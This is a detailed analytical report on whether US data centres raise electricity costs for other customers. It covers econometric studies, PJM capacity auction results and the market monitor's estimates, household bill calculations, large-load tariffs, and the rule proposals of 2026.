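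Both county studies also measured gains to residents. For the same 2.7-fold increase in data-centre revenue, Alvarez and colleagues find 3.9% more jobs, 8.2% more income and house prices about 8% higher by 2020. Yue and Zeng find that a first data centre eventually raises employment by about 3.5%, wages by 5% and household income by 1.9%, though job and wage gains are negligible in less populous counties. They do not report house prices, but find a 16% rise in building permits. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that data-centre counties were growing faster before the facilities arrived. After allowing for this, it finds 100–200 extra jobs in a typical county, house prices 2–5% higher and no change in wages.

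### What wholesale prices add

Household rates respond slowly, so wholesale prices may show an effect earlier. Kay and colleagues used their model of fossil-fuel plants to work out which units would have run each hour from 2021 to 2025 without data centres. They estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices nationwide by an average of 2–6%. The increase was over 10%, or about $5 per MWh, in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas. It was less than $1 per MWh in Texas, which they attribute to the state's rapid construction of new supply.

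Kay and colleagues estimate a 1–3% increase in household prices, half the 2–6% wholesale increase, because energy makes up about half of the retail price. This is a rough upper estimate for states with regulated utilities, including much of the Virginia–Carolinas region, because households there pay average costs rather than the full increase in the modelled price.

The model also keeps power plants and flows between regions as they actually were. Without data centres, a region might have imported less power, and some plants might have closed or never opened. The estimate therefore measures short-run pressure on prices, not the level at which they would have settled without data centres.

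Ryu and Hiatt found a larger wholesale effect using actual prices in 55 zones of four regional grids. In the year after a data centre entered a zone, the price rose by $3.44 per MWh more than it did elsewhere. But Kay and colleagues estimated that all data centres together had raised prices nationally by only $0.50 to $2 per MWh by late 2025. A typical opening seems unlikely to have a larger effect than that by itself, so the $3.44 probably includes the effects of other things that were raising prices in the same places.

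### Have other customers subsidised data centres?

Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 quantitative studies and found no evidence that other customers had historically subsidised data centres. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication. E3, which wrote the review, also wrote some of the studies in it. One of these, funded by Amazon, found that each Amazon data centre paid its utility on average $3.4 million more than the extra cost of serving it, across four utilities. Another, for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, concluded that data centres there were paying their share of costs.

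These findings are compatible with higher bills. Subsidy studies test whether a customer pays the cost of serving it, but they usually take the market price of power as given and don't test whether the customer pushed that price up. In the example at the start, the new buyer paid the full price for all 20 units, and the existing buyers still lost $360.

Utility accounts can also hide who caused a cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 transmission projects to connect data centres in seven PJM states in 2024, at a cost of about $4.4 billion. The filings described only six as costing other customers nothing. Beer and colleagues respond that special contracts may have covered part of the rest and that the $4.4 billion is not an audited measure of harm, but they accept that it is hard to tell from the filings.

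### Evidence from Ireland

Nearly all of this research is American. Ireland is the obvious place to study next, because data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to its Central Statistics Office. Virginia is the only American state with a comparable share. Irish households also pay some of the highest electricity prices in the European Union.

That isn't conclusive, because Ireland depends heavily on imported gas and has a scattered population that is expensive to connect. The methods in the American studies would not work well there, because the whole island shares one wholesale market with a single price, which leaves no unaffected area for comparison. An Irish estimate would need a model of the power system with and without the data centres, like the one Kay and colleagues built, and would depend on assumptions about what Ireland would have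 built without them.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it compares | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues and later LBNL figures | States with faster and slower growth in demand | To 2025 | Smaller price rises where demand grew, except in PJM |
| Watten and colleagues | States in the same region, using highway plans | 2015–2024 | Household prices 0.35% lower for 10% more capacity |
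| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with more and less data-centre growth | 1995–2020 | Higher average prices for all customers, but not within states |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after a first data centre | 2010–2024 | Household prices 3.6% higher where utilities are small |
| Ryu and Hiatt | Utilities with more and less data-centre capacity | 2015–2025 | Household prices 0.62% higher for a doubling |
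| Kay and colleagues | A model with and without data centres | 2021–2025 | Wholesale prices 2–6% higher |

On a monthly bill of $150, the household results run from about $9 less, if the 6% fall is right, to about $5 more.

Part of the disagreement comes from geography, because comparing places misses any price increase they share. Watten and colleagues compare Pennsylvania with Maryland, New Jersey and Delaware, which all buy power through PJM, so their comparison would miss a PJM-wide price rise. They also tested for effects from neighbouring states, but highway plans barely predict the neighbours' data centres (F = 0.7), so the test can't rule out those effects.

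County studies have a similar problem within each utility's territory, so Yue and Zeng concentrated on small utilities. That probably explains much of the gap between their result and the state averages. A small utility may have to buy extra power at the market price or build a substation for one customer, and it has few other customers to share the cost. A large utility with spare capacity can connect the same data centre with little effect on its costs. Both results can be right, because most Americans are customers of large utilities and the state averages mostly reflect those utilities.

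The studies also allow different amounts of time for supply to respond. Kay and colleagues hold the power plants fixed, so extra demand can only raise costs. Watten and colleagues cover ten years, long enough for utilities to build cheaper plants and spread the cost of their networks, the average-cost effect described in the previous section. The costs of new lines also arrive late. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) reports a lag in grid construction three years after a county's first data centre. Yue and Zeng's price comparison stops at three years, so it may miss some later costs.

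These studies count data centres of every kind, so none isolates the effect of AI. Older data centres mostly handled websites, office software and storage. Alvarez and colleagues' price data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

Even data from 2024 are old for this question, because most utilities still had spare capacity then. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse their result. Gas turbines have long waiting lists, transformers are scarce, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and federal approvals for wind and solar projects have stalled. In Kay and colleagues' model, data centres raised wholesale prices by 2–6% up to 2025, and would raise them by about 20% in 2028 if companies build a moderate share of what they have announced, or by 50% if they build all of it and run it at full power.

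The price data that end in 2024 also miss the higher capacity charges that PJM's customers began paying in June 2025. Berkeley Lab's figures include 2025, and in PJM they no longer show lower prices alongside growing demand.

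## How much have data centres added to capacity charges in the largest US power market?

In June 2025 the price of capacity in most of PJM's region rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and PJM's auctions have since set prices of $325 to $334 for the years up to May 2029. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges for these four years to data centres, according to figures that its president, Joseph Bowring, gave Utility Dive. The monitor estimated this by rerunning PJM's auctions without the data centres. How reliable the estimate is depends on how the auction turns demand into a price.

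### From a demand forecast to one price

PJM buys capacity for delivery years that run from June to the following May. It normally holds the main auction three years ahead, but held the latest one, for 2028/29, about 23 months ahead. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator.

PJM forecasts the region's peak demand from weather, economic trends and the equipment people use, then adds the large new customers that local utilities tell it to expect. Most future data centres enter the forecast this way, so it partly depends on what utilities believe about projects that may never open. PJM recently tightened its rules so that large projects count as firm only if they have a financial commitment and a service, construction or supply agreement.

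PJM then sets a reserve target. It simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and plant breakdowns to find how much spare capacity it needs to avoid cutting customers off more than about one day in ten years. For 2028/29 the target is 20% of the forecast peak.

PJM doesn't credit a plant with its full capacity, because any plant may be unavailable when the grid needs it most. For 2027/28, 100 MW of eight-hour batteries count as 70 MW. The auction uses only these accredited megawatts. Its 2028/29 target was 156,013 accredited MW, against a forecast peak demand of about 166,000 ordinary MW.

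Most customers have no way to say what reliability is worth to them, so PJM draws a demand curve for them. PJM pays a ceiling price if plants offer 99% of the target or less, half the ceiling at 101.5% and nothing at 106%. The ceiling is 115% of the yearly cost of a new gas-turbine plant, minus 75% of what the plant would earn from selling energy and related services.

Plant owners then offer their capacity, and most existing plants have to take part. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it reaches the demand curve, and pays the price at that point to every plant it has accepted, even those that offered capacity for far less. Electricity suppliers pay that price for the capacity their customers need.

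The curve is steep. Suppose the target is 150,000 MW, the price ceiling is $500, and plants offer exactly 150,000 MW at low prices. The auction price would be $400. If lower demand cut the target by 5%, to 142,500 MW, the same plants would cover 105% of it and the price would fall by about 90%, to about $41.

### High prices and little new supply

The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The prices applied to most of the region, but a few zones paid more in some years.

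| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total value | Reserve bought | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The 2027/28 auction was the first in which the whole region fell short of its target, according to PJM (2025). The 2028/29 auction fell short again, by 6,831 MW. PJM says the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but PJM would have to run the grid with thinner reserves and more risk.

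High prices are meant to attract new plants but have so far brought in very few. In the 2028/29 auction PJM bought 317 MW from new plants and 208 MW from upgrades to existing or planned ones, together about 0.3% of the target. The region's total supply, before accreditation, was 202,288 MW, slightly less than the 202,377 MW it had for 2024/25, when the price was less than a tenth as high. Accredited offers rose by 3,447 MW from the previous auction, mainly because PJM raised its ratings of plants and owners held less capacity out of the auction.

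The turbine shortage and slow permits mentioned earlier are part of the explanation. Beer and colleagues cite an estimate that new plants in PJM have historically taken eight years to come online, so an auction held 23 months ahead is far too late to prompt anyone to start building one. Meanwhile, coal plants offered 3,541 MW less capacity than a year earlier, mostly because of planned closures.

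The auction also fixes the price for only one year, while a power plant takes decades to pay for itself. A developer who sees $325 for 2028/29 has no assurance about the price for 2029/30. The price could collapse if many of the forecast data centres never open, and PJM is also considering large changes to the rules. Lahvis and colleagues therefore doubt that higher one-year prices alone would bring in enough supply. PJM concluded in May 2026 that its capacity market can't secure enough capacity in its present form.

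### The price cap

A political deal kept prices from rising further. After the price jumped for 2025/26, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, reached an agreement with PJM to keep it between roughly $175 and $325 in the next two auctions. PJM applied the same limits to the auction for 2028/29, and all three auctions ended at the cap.

| Delivery year | Actual price | Simulated price without the limits | Extra cost without the limits |
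|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $3.2 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $13.3 billion |

The prices come from PJM. The extra costs come from the monitor for the first two years and from PJM for the last. These costs total about $26 billion, nearly as much as the monitor attributes to data centres. In the 2028/29 simulation, the price in ComEd's zone in northern Illinois would have been $776.69.

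PJM ran the simulation with plant owners' actual offers, and it would have bought only 77 MW more. Almost all of the extra $13.3 billion in that auction would therefore have gone to capacity that PJM got anyway. PJM cautions that owners might have offered differently without the limits, and that a low cap can discourage investment. The effect on investment matters if the cap lasts, but turbines and grid connections are so hard to get that a higher price seems unlikely to produce many plants by 2028.

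### Running the auction again without data centres

The monitor estimates data centres' effect by taking their load out of PJM's forecast, which lowers the reserve target and shifts the demand curve. It then recalculates the auction result with the plants' offers unchanged, and attributes the fall in total charges to data centres.

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) estimates that data centres added $23.1 billion to capacity charges across the first three auctions, including $7.3 billion for 2026/27 and $6.5 billion for 2027/28. That leaves $9.3 billion for 2025/26. The $6.3 billion figure for 2028/29 comes from an email Bowring sent to Utility Dive before the monitor had published its analysis.

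| Delivery year | Data-centre load in the forecast | Actual total | Total without data centres | Attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $16.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | Not available | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

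The monitor often expresses the same result as a percentage increase, which sounds larger. The $6.5 billion for 2027/28 is 40% of the auction's total cost, but a 65.5% increase on what the auction would have cost without data centres.

Data-centre load more than doubled between 2025/26 and 2027/28, yet the cost attributed to it fell by almost a third, probably because the cap stopped the actual price from rising with demand and the floor stopped the rerun price from falling far. The total in the 2026/27 rerun works out at about $180 per megawatt-day, barely above the floor. Without the cap, the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion, about $16 billion more than the rerun, instead of $6.5 billion more. The fall in attributed cost therefore doesn't mean that data centres are putting less pressure on the market.

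### Data centres that don't exist yet

Published figures differ in which data centres they count. The $23.1 billion covers both existing data centres and those in the forecast. Utility Dive also reported the monitor's figure of $21.3 billion for the same three auctions, which covers only the forecast load above what existing centres use. The $29.4 billion adds $6.3 billion for 2028/29 to the $23.1 billion, so it appears to count both kinds.

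The two figures are close because most of the attributed cost comes from data centres that had not been built when PJM held the auctions. For 2027/28, about 13,000 of the 17,000 MW was forecast growth, and the monitor attributes $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion to that growth. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports the same result as a 61% increase from unbuilt centres and 4% from existing ones. All the capacity in the auctions for the three years cost $47 billion, though *Watchdog*'s headline attributes that whole amount to forecasts of unbuilt data centres.

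The 61% and 4% depend on which load the monitor removes first, so they don't cleanly divide responsibility. Removing the forecast growth brings the price most of the way down to the floor, so also removing the existing centres can lower it only a little further. If the monitor had removed only the existing 4,000 MW and kept the forecast growth, the region would still have been short of capacity and the price would probably have stayed at the cap.

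The same arithmetic applies to 2028/29, when accepted capacity reached about 95% of the target. On PJM's demand curve, the price would have stayed at $325 until capacity reached about 101%, so the forecast peak would have had to be nearly 9,000 MW lower before the price began to fall. No single data centre, however large, changed what anyone pays for capacity that year, and their cost shows up only when many are removed from the calculation together.

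After the 2027/28 auction, PJM cut its summer peak forecast for that year by 4,400 MW, according to R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*. The higher forecast probably did little to raise the price, because with the lower one the region would still have been over 2,000 MW short and the price would still have reached the cap. But the cut shows how much of the projected shortage depends on projects whose timing is unknown. PJM can correct some forecast errors in smaller, later auctions.

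### How much of the first price jump was due to data centres?

In a study funded by the Data Center Coalition, Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the increase from $29 to $270 to growth in demand. They built a simplified model of the two auctions and changed one cause at a time. Because the effect of each cause depends on which others have already changed, they tried every order and averaged the results.

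Demand growth added $121, about 93% of which is attributed to data centres. Plant closures that outpaced new construction added $89, and changes to the market rules added $82. A lower estimate of what a new gas plant needs to earn from capacity took off about $25. So did the return to the auction of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, which had previously arranged its capacity separately.

PJM changed its rules to give fossil-fuel plants lower ratings, because many gas plants had failed in a severe winter storm in December 2022. It also raised the reserve target. Over 9,000 MW of plants closed between 2023 and 2025. These changes would have made capacity more expensive even if no data centre had opened.

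The monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centres, about three-quarters of the rise in the auction's total value, while Beer and colleagues attribute half of the price rise to them. Much of the gap comes from the different comparisons they make. Beer and colleagues compare two auctions, between which the forecast peak grew by 3,200 MW. The monitor estimates what the auction would have cost with no data centres, which removes 7,927 MW of demand, including demand from centres that had been running for years.

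The increase is also hard to divide among its causes. When spare capacity has nearly run out, removing any one of several causes would bring the price down sharply, so the separate effects add up to more than the whole increase. In earlier reruns of the same auction, the monitor changed various market rules but left the data centres in, and got totals between $6.7 billion and $12.0 billion. The rule changes behind the lowest total would have saved $8 billion, and removing the data centres would have saved $9.3 billion. Those savings add up to $17.3 billion, but the total had risen by only $12.5 billion.

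PJM (2024) made a similar objection to those earlier reruns, accepting the simulations but disputing the conclusions. The monitor had found that PJM's new way of rating plants raised the auction's revenue by 49%. PJM answered that the new rules explained less than 20% of the decline in spare capacity since the previous auction. Both can be right, because losing the last few thousand megawatts of spare capacity raises the price much more than losing the first few thousand.

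Other causes matter less in the later auctions. Beer and colleagues find that higher peak demand drove much of the further price increase for 2026/27, but that for 2027/28 the effect of growing demand is difficult to separate from that of the lack of new supply. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blames the shortage on both the surge in data-centre load and global supply chains.

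### Would the same power plants have been there?

The monitor assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centres. That is reasonable for new construction, because the high prices attracted so few new plants that removing their 525 MW from the 2028/29 rerun would hardly change the result.

Plant closures are a bigger worry. Without data centres, prices would have stayed lower for longer and more old plants might have shut, which would have pushed the price back up. In the earlier example, the price fell from $400 to $41 when the target fell by 5%. If 4,500 MW of plants had closed because of the low price, the price would have fallen only to about $216. The effect of the data centres would then be $184, about half of the $359 estimated with supply held fixed.

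In PJM's figures, supply appears to respond somewhat to price. Generating capacity was 198,700 MW for 2021/22, when the price was $140. Three auctions at $50 or less followed, and by 2025/26 capacity had fallen to 186,100 MW. It then rose to 193,400 MW for 2028/29, though that total includes a good deal of solar power, which adds little accredited capacity. Many coal plants would have closed in those years whatever the auction price, so price can't explain all of the change. But the demand curve is so steep that even a small response would matter.

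The $29.4 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much data centres raised costs in these four auctions, given the plants that existed. It is probably too high if the comparison is with a world where data centres had never been built and plant owners had adjusted. The price limits, however, lower the estimate by narrowing the gap between the actual auctions and the reruns. I would trust the direction and rough size of the effect, several billion dollars a year, much more than the exact figure. The monitor is campaigning for data centres to bring their own new power plants, but its findings are consistent with those of studies whose sponsors lean the other way.

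### What customers actually pay

Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) somewhat overstates the case in describing the first $23 billion as a cost that data centres have imposed on existing customers, because data centres pay capacity charges too, alongside households, shops, factories and offices. If all the data centres in the 2027/28 forecast opened, they would make up about a tenth of peak demand and pay roughly that share of the charges.

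Not every customer pays the auction price. PJM notes that its $16.4 billion total is not what customers pay overall, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts. A utility that buys capacity at $325 and earns $325 on its own plants can break even, so its customers may see little effect.

By the end of November 2026, about $13 billion of the $29.4 billion had come due, on the monitor's figures. That covers one and a half of the four delivery years, which run until May 2029. The total leaves out any effect of data centres on energy prices and transmission charges, both of which the monitor says they have raised. Most of the $29.4 billion is a transfer to the owners of existing plants.

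For a home that uses 2 kilowatts (0.002 megawatts) at the peak, the calculation is:

monthly charge = 0.002 × price per megawatt-day × 30.4 days

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, the household's capacity charge is about $1.80 a month. At the 2028/29 price of $325 it is $19.80, an increase of $18 if the household is fully exposed to the auction price. Adjusting for accredited megawatts would lower the 2028/29 charge to about $18.60. If the market monitor's estimates of the data centres' share are right, they account for about $10 a month of the charge in 2025/26 and $8 in 2028/29. Without the price cap, the 2028/29 charge would have been almost $34.

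Wholesale accounts provide a check on the calculation. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), capacity cost $4.16 per MWh in May 2025 and $18.12 in June, when the new price took effect. The average, weighted by monthly electricity use, was about $3.80 from January to May and $19.30 from June to December. The difference is 1.5 cents per kWh, or $14 a month for a home using 900 kWh. The formula gives $14.70 for the same price increase.

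Actual bills rose by more than that in some places. In New Jersey, average bills were roughly 17–20% higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Default supply contracts there protect customers from swings in energy prices but generally not from capacity prices, so the auction result feeds directly into their bills. On a $150 bill, a 17–20% increase is $26–30, and full exposure to the capacity price would explain about half of that increase.

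Across PJM, the energy part of wholesale cost rose by $16.69 per MWh between 2024 and 2025, while the capacity part rose by $9.48, though the new capacity price applied for only seven months of 2025. PJM's market monitor attributes 58.5% of the rise in hourly energy prices to fuel and similar costs. Data centres probably contributed to the rest of that rise, but even in PJM they were far from the whole reason bills went up in 2025.

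In Maryland, the effect varied by utility. In its notice *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, the state's consumer advocate expected many households to pay slightly more in 2026/27, on top of a much larger increase the year before, while customers of Baltimore Gas and Electric might pay slightly less after credits. According to a study that Beer and colleagues cite, Dominion's customers in Virginia have seen only a minor effect on their rates because the utility owns power plants. New Jersey households can therefore pay more than many Virginia households for the capacity that Virginia's data centres need.

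## Can electricity rates and rules make data centres pay their own way?

Rates and contracts can make a data centre pay for most of the lines and power plants that a utility builds for it. They do much less to limit market prices, and higher market prices are the main way data centres have raised costs for PJM's other customers. PJM proposed two rules in 2026 to deal with this, but neither was in force in early December.

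### How regulators divide a utility's costs

A state commission decides how much a utility may collect in a year, then divides that total among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. Fuel costs depend on how many kWh customers use, the cost of plants and high-voltage lines depends mostly on peak demand, and the cost of meters and billing depends on the number of customers. Each class pays its share of each cost in proportion to its own kWh, peak demand or customer numbers.

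This method divides costs by share of peak demand, regardless of which customer made the utility build something. Suppose a transmission network costs $500 million a year, and a new data centre accounts for 10% of peak demand once it opens. If it needs new lines costing $40 million a year, the network now costs $540 million and the data centre pays 10% of that, or $54 million. That more than covers its own lines, and the other customers pay $14 million less than before. But if the new lines cost $80 million a year, the data centre pays $58 million and the others pay $22 million more than before. The other customers' bill stays the same if the new lines cost about $56 million a year.

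Some costs spread well beyond one utility's customers. PJM charges half the cost of its largest new transmission lines to the whole region in proportion to demand, so households in New Jersey help pay for lines that serve data centres in Virginia. Consumer advocates from five states complain that a 2026 federal order on connecting large customers in PJM doesn't settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, Utility Dive).

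A customer can also shrink its share by using little power in the hours used to calculate it, as the Texas rule allows. Some PJM customers with on-site generators could subtract the generators' output from their demand before PJM calculated their transmission charges, even though they still relied on the grid for backup. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, found that this shifted costs to other customers. It told PJM to set a new limit on the practice, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*.

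### Tests for cost-shifting

Virginia's legislature commissioned the best-known test from its audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which hired E3 to do the modelling. The commission's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) found that data centres were paying their share. It also projected that by 2040 a typical Dominion household could pay $14–37 a month more for generation and transmission, after adjusting for inflation.

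Both findings can be right. New plants and lines tend to cost more than the old ones, so even when a commission divides the larger total fairly, every class of customer can end up paying more.

Amazon commissioned the other E3 study, which found the $3.4 million surplus per data centre mentioned earlier. That figure is for a typical 100 MW site. If the site runs at 85% of capacity, the surplus is a little under half a cent per kWh, so a modest underestimate of the cost of new plants or lines would eliminate it. The study also covered only four utilities, too few to show what happens elsewhere.

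Critics focus on costs that such studies can miss. In its count of connection projects, described earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists found $4.4 billion of lines whose costs mostly went into ordinary transmission charges. Mike Jacobs of the same group argues in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (2026) that utilities have little reason to object, because data centres give them a rare chance to increase sales, investment and profit. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so a larger network means larger profits even if some of it proves unnecessary.

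Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) and found that utilities often serve data centres under special contracts whose terms the public can't see. They argue that a utility competing for a data centre can offer it a low price and then, at the next rate review, ask its other customers to make up the difference. Because the contracts are confidential, Martin and Peskoe can't say how much money has moved this way. The E3 studies give figures, but only for a handful of utilities.

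### What a large-load tariff requires

Many utilities now have a large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms for very large customers. The main term is a minimum payment. The customer reserves an amount of power and pays for most of it, used or not, usually for ten years or more. A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee, often several years of minimum payments. Utilities also ask for collateral, such as cash, a bank guarantee or a promise from the parent company. Without it, a developer could avoid these payments by setting up a separate company for each building and letting that company go bankrupt.

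Virginia's regulator approved such a tariff for Dominion in November 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and covers customers with demand of 25 MW or more. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generating capacity.

Suppose a developer reserves 100 MW but never uses more than 50. To keep the numbers simple, assume that Dominion charges $8 a month per kilowatt for the wires and $10 for the power plants. The developer pays for fuel separately, based on how much electricity it uses.

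| Monthly bill | Wires | Power plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it used all 100 MW | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
| If it paid only for the 50 MW it used | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| With the minimum payments | $680,000 | $600,000 | $1,280,000 |

The developer owes $1.28 million a month, or $15.4 million a year, and would owe the same if it used no electricity. That is 42% more than it would pay for its actual use, but $520,000 a month less than Dominion would collect from a site running at full size. If Dominion had built for the full 100 MW, it would have to recover the difference elsewhere.

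Most of that gap, $400,000, is for power plants. Dominion may be able to fill it by selling the 40 MW of spare generating capacity to other customers. At the PJM auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, 40 MW earns about $395,000 a month, but at the 2024/25 price of $29 it would earn only $35,000. If many data centres failed to open at once, the capacity price would probably fall just when Dominion needed to sell. Other customers may not want a half-empty substation beside an unfinished data centre, which is a good reason to set a higher minimum for the wires.

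Ohio's regulator approved a similar tariff for AEP Ohio in 2025, with a minimum payment of 85% for 12 years. The utility then reported that data centre connection requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some developers may have gone to other utilities, but many were probably reserving power in several places or had no firm plans. Discouraging such requests helps customers across PJM, because the requests can end up in the forecasts that set demand in the capacity auction. But AEP Ohio owns only wires, so its minimum payments don't directly protect households from capacity prices.

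### Who pays if the data centre never arrives?

If a regulated utility builds a plant for a data centre that doesn't open, the state commission decides who bears the loss. It can refuse to let the utility charge customers for imprudent spending, which leaves shareholders with the loss. But commissions generally judge spending by what the utility knew at the time, and a signed request from a well-known company makes the plant look reasonable, so the remaining customers usually pay. An independent power company can't recover the loss this way, so its investors bear it unless another buyer appears.

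A long contract reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because power plants and lines usually outlast the contract. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment with a 40-year life and recovers the cost in equal yearly amounts. When a 14-year contract ends, $650 million is still outstanding. Unless the data centre stays or another customer takes its place, the other customers are responsible for $650 million of equipment they may not need. Louisiana faces a version of this problem, since in 2025 its regulator approved three gas plants for a Meta data centre with a 15-year contract.

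The US Department of Energy wants PJM to track projects that shrink, are delayed or disappear, so that the customers responsible for new plants pay for them, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). A register would help establish who asked for a plant, but a developer that has gone out of business can't pay for one, so developers would also need to post collateral.

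### The rules proposed since the start of 2026

Most of the new measures aim at the cost of generating capacity, which ordinary large-load tariffs cover only where the utility owns power plants.

| Measure | What data centres would take on | What other customers would still face | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | The cost of new plants and connections | Price rises while plants are under construction | Voluntary, signed in March |
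| PJM's curtailment plan | Power cuts in a shortage, unless they bring capacity | The effect of data centres already running | FERC rejected most of it in October |
| PJM's backstop purchase | The cost of new plants, if states pass it on to them | The high price paid to existing plants | Amended plan before FERC, with bids due in March 2027 |
| Market monitor's design | The cost and risk of new plants | The effect of data centres already running | Proposal only |
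| Oregon's 2025 law | The cost of serving them, under separate rates | Higher regional wholesale prices | In force |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the new generation their data centres need, and to pay for that generation and the grid upgrades whether or not they use them. This corresponds to the case in the opening worked example where the new buyer brings 20 units of supply and the price stays at $10.

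The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it, so its effect depends on what utilities and states write into contracts. It doesn't bind the many developers who build data centres and lease them out. A data centre can also open years before the plant meant to supply it. Until then, the data centre competes with everyone else for existing supply, even if its owner eventually keeps every promise.

### PJM's plan to cut off data centres first

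PJM doesn't need to buy capacity for a data centre that it can cut off at peak demand. Its Interim Resource Adequacy Service, filed with FERC on 13 August 2026, would have applied this principle to new customers of 50 MW or more. Chilsen (2026) explains on the website of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, that these customers would have had to either arrange their own capacity or accept power cuts during heatwaves and cold snaps from June 2027. PJM would have cut their supply before taking other pre-emergency measures.

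The plan would also have removed data centres without their own capacity from the auction's demand. PJM's board had initially wanted to include them, which would have made other customers help buy capacity for data centres that PJM intended to switch off. But the price in the 2028/29 auction would have fallen below the cap only if PJM had removed nearly 9,000 MW of peak demand. If only a few data centres had accepted power cuts, blackouts would have been less likely for everyone else, but nobody's bill would have fallen.

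Under the plan, data centres could be paid for the power cuts, and the states would decide which customers covered the payments. According to Chilsen, PJM pointed out that the companies could waive the money and that those that had signed the pledge were obliged to. Otherwise, households might have paid data centres to switch off during a shortage that data centres had caused.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against some customers (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It kept only two small pieces (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). The decision left the question of power cuts largely to the states (summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

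The market monitor had already tried a simpler idea, a queue that would keep large customers from connecting until the region had enough capacity and transmission to serve them. It filed a complaint with FERC in November 2025, but FERC denied the complaint, RTO Insider reports.

PJM tried again on 16 November, when it proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could bring new plants and new demand onto the grid at closer to the same time, but it wouldn't by itself decide who pays for them.

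### Buying new power plants for data centres

The backstop is a one-off purchase to fill the shortfall of about 6,800 MW left by the 2028/29 auction. PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new suppliers, at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. That is almost exactly the price that PJM's simulation gave for 2028/29 without the auction's price cap. FERC largely accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, and its concerns centred on how PJM would divide the costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

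Under the amended plan that PJM (2026) filed on 29 October, each zone would pay in proportion to the expected growth in its large customers' demand between summer 2026 and 2028/29. For example, a zone expecting 900 MW of growth out of 3,000 MW across the region would pay 30% of the cost. The companies that supply customers in the zone would pay the charge. They would have to post collateral and keep paying even if they left PJM.

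PJM has no rule for what happens after that. A state could make suppliers collect the whole charge from data centres, or let suppliers spread it over every household in the zone. When PJM filed the original version, it said that success depended on the states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

At the maximum price, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. The yearly cost is far below the $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centres for 2028/29. Most of that $6.3 billion goes to existing plants.

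But the backstop isn't large enough to lower the price. It would raise capacity to 100% of the target, just short of the level at which the price drops below the cap. Customers would get a more reliable grid, but their bills would stay much the same unless more supply followed.

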